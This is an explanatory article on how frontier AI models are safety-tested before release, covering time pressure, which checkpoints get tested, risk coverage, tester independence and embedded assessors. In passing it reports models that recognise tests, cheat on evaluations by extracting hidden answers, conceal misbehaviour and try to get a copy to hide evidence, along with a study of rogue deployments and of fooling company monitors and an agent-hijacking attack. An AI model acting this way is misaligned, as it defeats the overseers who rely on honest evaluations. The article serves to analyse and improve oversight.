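Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems. If the model had harmful aims, it might have been able to influence the tests meant to reveal them. Anthropic warned that, with development schedules still compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

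Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims of its own, and it had found no evidence of such aims. This reasoning is slightly circular, because some of the tests that found no evidence presumably depended on software the model had helped to fix. But Anthropic also had evidence from other methods, including an examination of the model's internal workings and tests by UK AISI. It did not say that time pressure had made it skip a test or miss a result.

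A company can save time by having software run more attempts, and it can save more by having a model repair that software and interpret the results, but people may then understand less of what happened. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that most of the system card was "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days, which he thought was not enough. He said he would probably have been fine with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly, so his main objection was to how little the testing could establish.

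### What testers have found in a few days

Short tests can lead to serious findings. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in hacking. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and internal evaluations "over the past few days". One of the two ways to reach the threshold, as OpenAI defines it, is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI delayed the release and later concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. METR had also caught o3 cheating during a short evaluation.

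It is much easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. Testers need to see a model break into a well-protected system only once or twice to know that it can, and once they have, the length of the test matters little. If the model fails to break in, more attempts or better elicitation might still have changed the result. A short test is therefore more reliable when it finds a dangerous capability than when it finds none.

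How much a shorter test matters depends on what the developer does when it isn't sure. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical. A developer that treats every unresolved result as dangerous can use shorter tests, though it will sometimes delay a harmless model. Longer tests are much more necessary if the developer treats finding nothing as permission to release.

Developers can also test a model earlier than the final days before a launch. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 throughout training, including some without safety training, and then the version it meant to release. Different checkpoints did best in different areas, so its final assessment of dangerous capabilities included scores achieved by any of them. This is a sensible precaution because a weak result in the last round can't cancel a worrying earlier one. Testing earlier checkpoints helps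 less with a problem that first appears in the final version.

A gradual release can also provide some extra time. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested what GPT-5.6 Sol could do in biology before the model's limited release, with OpenAI's content filters switched off, and tested the safeguards only after that release. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers on the same test refuse more than 90%. SecureBio doesn't attribute the order of the tests to a lack of time. A weakness found during a limited release is less dangerous than one found after a general release, because only selected partners have the model.

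### When more days don't help

More time would not solve some problems with testing. The most awkward is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

In preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought the results proved little and gave no formal assessment. In a summary published by Anthropic, Apollo concluded that its work was not evidence "for or against the alignment" of the model. More time would have helped Apollo develop substantially different experiments, but another month of the existing ones probably wouldn't have produced better evidence.

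UK AISI spent three working days on an early version of the same model and found no case in which it sabotaged AI safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two older Claude models. That might look like progress. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either older model. It had become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less. (Apollo saw many more such remarks, perhaps because it used different tests or a different checkpoint.)

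The institute gave several reasons why it might have missed sabotage, and extra time would help with only some of them:

- The model might sabotage research extremely rarely. More attempts would help, and computers can make them quickly.
- The institute had tried a limited number of scenarios. With more days, its staff could have written others.
- The model might wait until it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. A million attempts in a test that it recognises could then all come out clean, and the 3/n rule would give a very low and completely misleading bound.

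Models that cheat cause a different problem, because testers may get plenty of results and still not know what they mean. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

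METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% range from 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the figure to more than 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

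With more time, METR could have closed the loopholes and reworded the instructions, since it thinks the wording can affect how often a model cheats. That would have been useful, but a more capable model may find loopholes that nobody thought to close. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems reasonable, but it means the conclusion rested largely on evidence from outside METR's own test.

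Information from the developer can sometimes reveal things that extra days of testing wouldn't. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. A tester with twice as much time but no access to the model's reasoning might have learned less.

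METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model behaves better, it may really have improved, or training may have taught it to avoid detection. METR argues that a traditional test before release cannot show which of these happened, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

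Test results are still useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know how far results apply outside the test setting. But he thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue long-term goals beyond their current task.

### Testing on a different schedule

METR has concluded that tests tied to a launch are the wrong kind for some risks. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. If such a model can do harm inside the company, the danger begins well before the launch date.

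METR published its alternative, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on 19 May 2026. The report assessed four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) rather than a single new model. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which confidential details could be published, and then wrote the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

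METR mainly investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It drew on benchmarks, on incidents that the companies had reported privately, and on eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

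METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against a company's efforts to shut it down. METR could not give this kind of upper bound for o1-preview. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), broader analysis and deeper access allowed METR to bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR calls periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at release.

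The assessment window ran for four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. That was about as long as METR had with GPT-5, and this time it had four companies to cover, so extra days were probably not the main advantage. METR did have much better information, and it could take another nine weeks to publish because no product release depended on the result.

Those nine weeks are also a weakness, because the companies kept developing their models in the meantime. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its reassuring conclusion could be relied on only for a short time. It has since carried out a second exercise.

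Periodic assessments also cannot replace tests before a launch when the concern is what customers might do with a model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger grows sharply the day the public gets access, and an assessment of the company three months earlier may not have included that model. METR still does both. Between its two company assessments, it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for its June release, and in September it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 the day that model came out.

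## Which model and which risks did the tests cover?

Outside testers often work on an earlier version of a model than the one customers get, and no company tests for every risk. A company can still truthfully announce that "the model was tested". OpenAI usually discloses in its system cards that testers had earlier versions, so the important question in those cases is how much the model changed afterwards. Readers are less likely to notice an untested risk, because a system card mostly describes the tests the company ran.

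### Checkpoints and released models

Testing a checkpoint leaves the developer time to retrain the model if testers find a problem. A checkpoint from near the end of development also usually resembles the released model, because most of a model's knowledge comes from the long first phase of training. But after the test, the developer may continue reinforcement learning, teach the model to refuse more requests or give it new tools, and any of these can change how the model would perform on the same tests.

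OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, together with o1 pro, which uses more computing power for each answer. At least one commentator who had read the system card closely thought METR had tested the finished o1. METR then confirmed that it had tested an earlier checkpoint and neither of the released versions. OpenAI had disclosed this in the system card, but if a careful reader can miss it there, someone who reads only the launch post will almost certainly miss it too.

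OpenAI wrote that it had given outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates for o3, but that METR had evaluated "earlier checkpoints". It does not explain the difference, though METR may have received the launch candidates too late to repeat its work. OpenAI also does not specify which versions produced the results from Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

OpenAI had been more precise three months earlier. Its system card for o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025) has a section called "Scope of testing" that identifies two checkpoints, a near-final one and the launched one. Red-teamers and participants in two persuasion studies used the near-final checkpoint, and OpenAI ran all its other evaluations on the launched model. It described the changes between the two as "small incremental post training improvements" and judged that the findings from the near-final checkpoint remained valid.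 Readers who doubt that judgement can see which results depend on it.

In the Financial Times's April 2025 report, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that OpenAI was still developing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

OpenAI could settle the matter by running its most important tests on both versions and publishing both scores. It probably has many of these scores already, since it tested o3 throughout training and ran a final automated round on the launch candidates. Tests in which the checkpoint came close to a threshold are the most worth repeating, because a small change could reverse their conclusions.

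The comparison needs enough attempts to detect a difference. Suppose each version attempts each of 100 tasks once, and the checkpoint solves 40 while the final model solves 47. Chance could easily explain this gap, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. Two versions that really differ by 10 points could therefore look "nearly identical". With 20 attempts at each task, the margin falls to about 3 points.

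A company that tests many checkpoints must also avoid choosing one that passed by luck. If ten checkpoints each have a real problem and an independent 10% chance of passing a test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Testing the chosen checkpoint again with new questions would usually expose the problem. Anthropic avoided this mistake in its capability evaluations of Opus 4.6 by taking into account the highest score that any checkpoint achieved.

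METR was among the named testers of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, but according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, it had an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. For AI research risk, this made METR's test more cautious, because if the stronger version stays below a threshold, the weaker one should too. thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay below its own threshold for speeding up AI research, but his evidence is little more than the difference between the versions.

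### The same model in different products

Even a test of the final model may not show how it behaves in a particular product, because companies add tools, filters and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on claude.ai, its consumer website, and through the API, the connection that programmers use. The model acknowledged other points of view 60.2% of the time on the website, where the system prompt tells it to be even-handed, and 41.4% of the time through the API.

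A system prompt can also bring out bad behaviour. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes giving Claude 4 Opus a prompt implying it was a misaligned superintelligence in 2028, and the model stayed in character tenaciously. This was a writing exercise, not a safety test, but it shows how far instructions can change a model's behaviour without further training.

Test results can also depend on the tools a model uses. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, Anthropic found kinds of misuse when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface that were absent or much rarer when it only exchanged text. Opus 4.5 had given similar results in the same environment, so the weakness was not new.

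Other companies and researchers build their own systems on top of a released model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that some scientific research agents complied with harmful requests more often than the language models they were built on. A developer can't test every such system before launch. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

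Testers can at least run their tests in the setting the claim is about. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers applying for grants, advises against testing through the API when the question is about a consumer chatbot.

### Versions trained for misuse

The Financial Times also questioned whether OpenAI had kept its promise to test for misuse involving biological weapons with fine-tuned versions of its models, which are trained further on specialised data. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI mentioned in its safety report on o3-mini that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models.

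Special training gives a better estimate of the worst case because a model can fail a test for several reasons. It may lack the knowledge, refuse to use it, or be bad at applying it to that kind of task. Testers can't try every prompt that millions of users will later think of, so they need some advantage over those users. If a model still fails after testers have removed its refusals and trained it on similar tasks, it more likely lacks the ability.

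Removing refusals alone can change test results a great deal. OpenAI trained "helpful-only" versions of o3 and o4-mini to answer without refusing. On long questions about creating a biological threat, these versions scored above 20% at each of the five stages, while the launch candidates refused every step of operational planning. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, the helpful-only o3 with internet access was the only model that kept up with the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company also gave government testers helpful-only versions, which let them measure capabilities and score harmful answers more precisely.

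But a helpful-only model may have had no extra training in biology. OpenAI lists custom post-training among its methods for o3, yet its biology results include none for a version trained on biological tasks. This gap matters because OpenAI wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so a modest improvement might be enough for a model to cross the High threshold.

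OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. It could also reasonably argue that most o3 users can't retrain the model freely, so a specially trained version would overstate what they can do. This is a good argument about ordinary customers, but a weaker one about a well-resourced group that steals the model.

The argument fails for models that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI did run a worst-case test on gpt-oss, its downloadable model of August 2025, by training a version of it to assist misuse in biology and hacking. Such a test matters less for a model like GPT-5, because OpenAI had already decided to treat it as High capability in biology as a precaution and apply the stronger safeguards.

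### What the tests of o3 left out

Readers can use the o3 system card to compare in some detail what OpenAI and its partners tested with what they left out. The table covers the main safety tests whose results appear in the card, except OpenAI's own tests of AI self-improvement.

| Risk and tester | Version tested | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and jailbreaks (OpenAI) | No checkpoint named | Some small samples, such as 30 prompts on extremist propaganda |
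| Unsafe answers about images (outside red-teamers) | Several near-final checkpoints, with pooled results | Red-teamers looked for conversations in which at least one model seemed unsafe |
| Biological and chemical weapons (OpenAI) | Launch candidates and helpful-only versions | Four sets of questions, all on biology; no laboratory work |
| Hacking (OpenAI) | Versions with and without refusals on the simulated networks | Publicly available exercises and two simulated networks |
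| Long tasks without human help (METR) | Earlier checkpoints | No results for the launch candidates |
| Deception and sabotage (Apollo Research) | Not specified | The sabotage test measured ability, not inclination |
| Hacking (Pattern Labs) | Not specified | 36 challenges |

The row on biological and chemical weapons shows how a category's name can suggest more testing than took place. OpenAI concluded from tests of biology that o3 was below the High threshold for both kinds of weapon. It said it prioritized biological threats because they are potentially more severe, and used them as indicators for the whole category. That is a defensible use of limited time. UK AISI did test chemistry, but OpenAI mentions this work without giving the results.

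The categories had also changed. In January 2025 OpenAI assessed o3-mini in four areas: hacking, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated the model Low for hacking and Medium in the other three. By April OpenAI had dropped persuasion, along with radiological and nuclear weapons, from its tracked categories. It could therefore announce that o3 was below High "in all three categories" without giving any rating for persuasion.

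Readers could not have known from the launch post that there had recently been a fourth category, but o3 was not necessarily dangerous in the areas that OpenAI had dropped.

In its sabotage test, Apollo explicitly told o3 to sabotage another AI system, and the model showed some ability to do it. Apollo wanted to find out how much damage o3 could do if it already had that aim, so the result is not evidence that o3 would choose sabotage on its own.

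### Single questions and long conversations

A company can test the right model for the right risk and still ask the wrong questions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, sets out how the company thinks developers should design, run and report safety tests. In it, Anthropic admits that when it calls a new model safer than the last one, it means the new model did better on tests that somebody designed.

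One of Anthropic's main concerns is tests that consist of a single question. People often get harmful information out of a model gradually, the company wrote, so "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Business Standard describes the company's example of a user planning a romance scam who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

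Anthropic therefore recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This standard is much stricter than testing single messages, even when later messages are no harder than the first. A model that answers 98% of single messages properly would pass only about 90% of five-message conversations (0.98⁵). If the user becomes more skilful with each message, the model will do worse.

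Refusal rates can also mislead. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis who needs sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that even a good measure of harmful answers doesn't measure harm. It found that 79% of safety benchmarks score safety as pass or fail and ignore how severe a failure is.

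OpenAI's tests of o3 met some of these standards. OpenAI graded whether answers broke its content policy, and separately measured how often the model complied with harmless requests (84% for o3, compared with 86% for o1). But it describes the standard tests of harmful requests in terms of prompts and completions, without mentioning longer conversations.

Longer tests were already in use before November 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from a year earlier, has a separate section on multi-turn testing. But conversations described as multi-turn can still be quite short. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 60 single-turn and 40 multi-turn conversations in each category of harm, and the multi-turn ones average three turns. Many of these would end before the fifth message that worries Anthropic. Even if a model passed all 40 multi-turn conversations in a category, its failure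 rate on similar ones could be about 7%.

As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests that tests of users' wellbeing include at least 100 different items if the conversations are complex and 1,000 if they are single questions. Beam's totals cover all categories, so its numbers for any one category are smaller. Anthropic also warns that simulated users are imperfect stand-ins for real people, so a test with thousands of simulated conversations could still miss what an inventive user would try.

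### What a statement of scope would have to name

A useful statement of scope would specify which checkpoint the testers had, whether it could refuse requests, what tools and system prompt it used, and what changed before the release. It would also list the risk areas in enough detail to show, for example, whether the tests for "biological and chemical" weapons covered only biology.

A good account of the tests would also describe how much effort went into eliciting the model's abilities, because the same model can get very different scores. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. It also criticizes companies for mostly hiding their elicitation from outsiders. OpenAI did disclose the number of attempts in o3's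 hacking exercises, stating that o3 solved 59% of the professional-level tasks when allowed 12 attempts at each.

Finally, the statement would name important tests that the company left out and explain why. Companies would probably like this part least, and it can't be complete, since nobody can list every test they didn't run. But a company can list omitted tests that it had promised, that it ran on the previous model, or that its own framework calls for. For o3, OpenAI could have written that it had not tested a version trained on biological tasks and had stopped rating persuasion. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes more broadly that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including those about scope and limits.

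Existing guidance covers parts of this. UK AISI has published principles and a template of questions for testing safeguards against misuse, partly to standardise how developers present the results. The template is not designed to document tests of what a model can do without safeguards. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results, which would require developers to identify the model version they tested.

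In biology, at least, outsiders have often lacked the information to interpret companies' test results. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research institute Epoch AI, found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI could clearly interpret the results of only these question sets. The other evaluations may well be more realistic, but the companies had published too little about them to show what the scores meant.

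## How independent are the outside testers?

All outside testers depend on the developer to some extent, because only the developer can give them the model before release. But they differ a lot in who pays them and what they may publish. The phrase "external red-teaming" in a launch post could refer to testing by paid contractors, invited experts, nonprofit evaluators or government institutes.

### Four kinds of outside tester

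Contractors do a specific job for a fee. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require the tester, called a "Supplier," to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on the work.

Invited experts are individuals who know a field such as biology. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of them to invent scenarios for creating a biological threat and work through them with a helpful-only model. The experts then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The experts chose the scenarios, but OpenAI designed the exercise and reported the results in its system card.

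Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio use their own tests and usually publish their own reports. They can also test some models without asking permission. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists, three, all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.

Government institutes work with companies under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according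 to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. UK AISI met OpenAI weekly, tested versions with some protections removed, and filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

| Kind of tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractors | The developer | The developer sets the job; the contractor may choose the methods | Whatever the contract allows | The contractor, if the developer approves |
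| Invited experts | Usually the developer | The experts, within the developer's exercise | Sometimes a helpful-only version | Mostly the developer |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Often donors; the developer may give free use of its models | The evaluator | The model, sometimes with its raw reasoning and background information | The evaluator, often after the developer's review |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, within a voluntary agreement | Early versions, some without safeguards | The institute or the developer |

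These categories overlap in practice. A nonprofit that accepts OpenAI's offer of payment is also a contractor, and some experts may work for free.

No outside tester can delay a release on its own authority, but governments have the most influence. OpenAI restricted its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request. Nathan Labenz's account of the GPT-4 red team suggests that individual experts have the least influence.

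### METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol

In a note on its independence at the start of its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before publication. Lawyers might well need to check a report for trade secrets, but it is less obvious why a communications team should have to approve it.

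METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review covered confidentiality and intellectual property, not METR's conclusions on safety. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on information public by then, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

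OpenAI's right to block conclusions mattered here because METR relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were still secret, OpenAI could have stopped METR from explaining a large part of its reasoning.

OpenAI does not seem to have used the review to remove everything unflattering. The published report describes the model cheating, concealing misbehaviour and, in some incidents, trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

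METR had been more specific about the redactions in its GPT-5 report the year before. Lucas Sato, of METR, wrote in an online comment that they covered details of the checklist OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. These redactions don't seem to hide a warning, though readers have to take METR's word for what was removed. METR wrote at the time that no other report on its website had needed such approval (according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*), but this was no longer true by June 2026.

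Approval terms can bias what the public reads even if nobody changes a conclusion. Suppose four groups test a model. Three find nothing alarming and publish. The fourth finds a serious problem but can support its claim only with internal logs, which the developer won't let it publish. The public then sees only the three reassuring reports, even though every sentence in them is true. Testers may also soften a passage before review because they expect an argument about it.

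OpenAI's contract excerpts treat work done with a non-public model as confidential, and "non-public" includes any version that OpenAI has not released by the time the tester wants to publish. Many testers work on earlier checkpoints that customers never get, so they could still need OpenAI's permission to publish long after the launch. Someone who tested the released version would be less restricted. One excerpt lets most confidentiality lapse after two years, but by then hardly anyone will be deciding whether to use the model.

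The same excerpts make the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester who signed it would need permission even to describe them. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and its contracts may differ. METR was evidently able to disclose the main terms of its agreement.

### Payment and access

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations. But AI companies give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this use of the tokens and its work on non-public models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

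Access may matter more to a tester than money, because a nonprofit can replace a fee with a donation, but only OpenAI can supply its unreleased models. Twelve of METR's 15 listed reports were partnerships with developers. Apollo Research depends more heavily on one developer. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments for system cards up to July 2026, 12 of them of OpenAI's models. Apollo would lose most of this work if that relationship ended.

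Some evidence suggests that dependence has not made Apollo timid. Its list includes the finding that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. Apollo also found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests at the highest rate it had observed. Companies evidently tolerate some bad publicity from their testers. But the list can't show which findings, if any, Apollo left out or was unable to publish.

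METR responds to these pressures mainly through disclosure. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it tries to reduce conflicts and reports those that remain. Disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give a report and makes it somewhat embarrassing for a company to abuse its rights, but the company still has those rights.

### Why developers restrict access

Companies have good reasons for some restrictions. METR itself considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property. Without confidentiality, developers would presumably share less, and the tests would get worse.

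A January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues on outside access to frontier models describes several ways secrets could get out. Some tests use log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word. A skilled evaluator can use them to work out details of the model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They could also learn how to get past a company's safety filters, knowledge that would help criminals if it leaked.

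The best argument for restricting publication is that some details are dangerous. If CAISI had published its attack on ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed the flaws, it would have put users at risk. Publishing a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen would also put people at risk. But OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, so this argument often supports a delay or the removal of a few technical details. It doesn't justify letting the developer decide whether the public learns that there was a problem.

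Testers can make leaks less likely. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it only by a codename. But colleagues who don't know about a project can't notice its mistakes.

### Grading access

Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for what testers get, divided into access to the model, information about it, and time. A tester with black-box access can only send the model requests and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities. White-box access lets the tester examine all of the internals and train the model further. Information can include training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards.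 Time ranges from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

They then define three levels and suggest when each might be suitable:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. It might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.
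- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. It suits the largest jumps in capability, and cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". They argue that with better access, testers would miss fewer dangerous abilities and could rule out false alarms.

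METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit a single level. METR had only black-box access, through the API, but it also received questionnaire answers and incident reports, which amount to more than minimal information. By the paper's criteria, a model that might have reached a Critical threshold would arguably have called for AL2 or AL3.

Charnock and colleagues recommend managing the security risks with methods from other industries. Companies could give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, log which files they open, or let them read sensitive documents only in a supervised room. A company short of staff could appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation and use an existing standard to save time on negotiating terms. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper draws on literature and discussions with experts, and does not measure how much more testers find at each level of access.

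The best-known standard is AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested. It also lists questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest that evaluators can answer publicly. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily, and because of it we know that SecureBio got less time with GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI had agreed to.

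That case shows that a voluntary standard can expose poor conditions without preventing them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, told NPR that companies often give evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this. An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but the company can then release the model without that evaluator's test.

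### The embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The idea addresses a weakness of ordinary outside tests. Evaluators normally see a model shortly before its launch and have to trust the company's account of how it trained the model. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research gave the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. He argued that only someone with deep access can find out whether the company trained it to do well on that test.

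Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and training data and can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

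Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A separate rule covers what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but also gives the company a say over testimony that might embarrass it. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest others.

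In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

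Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, however worrying they are. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly. This is a valuable internal safeguard, but it doesn't help outsiders check OpenAI's public claims.

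METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has the least independent role of the four. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, whom it will help to monitor and debug training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

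### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

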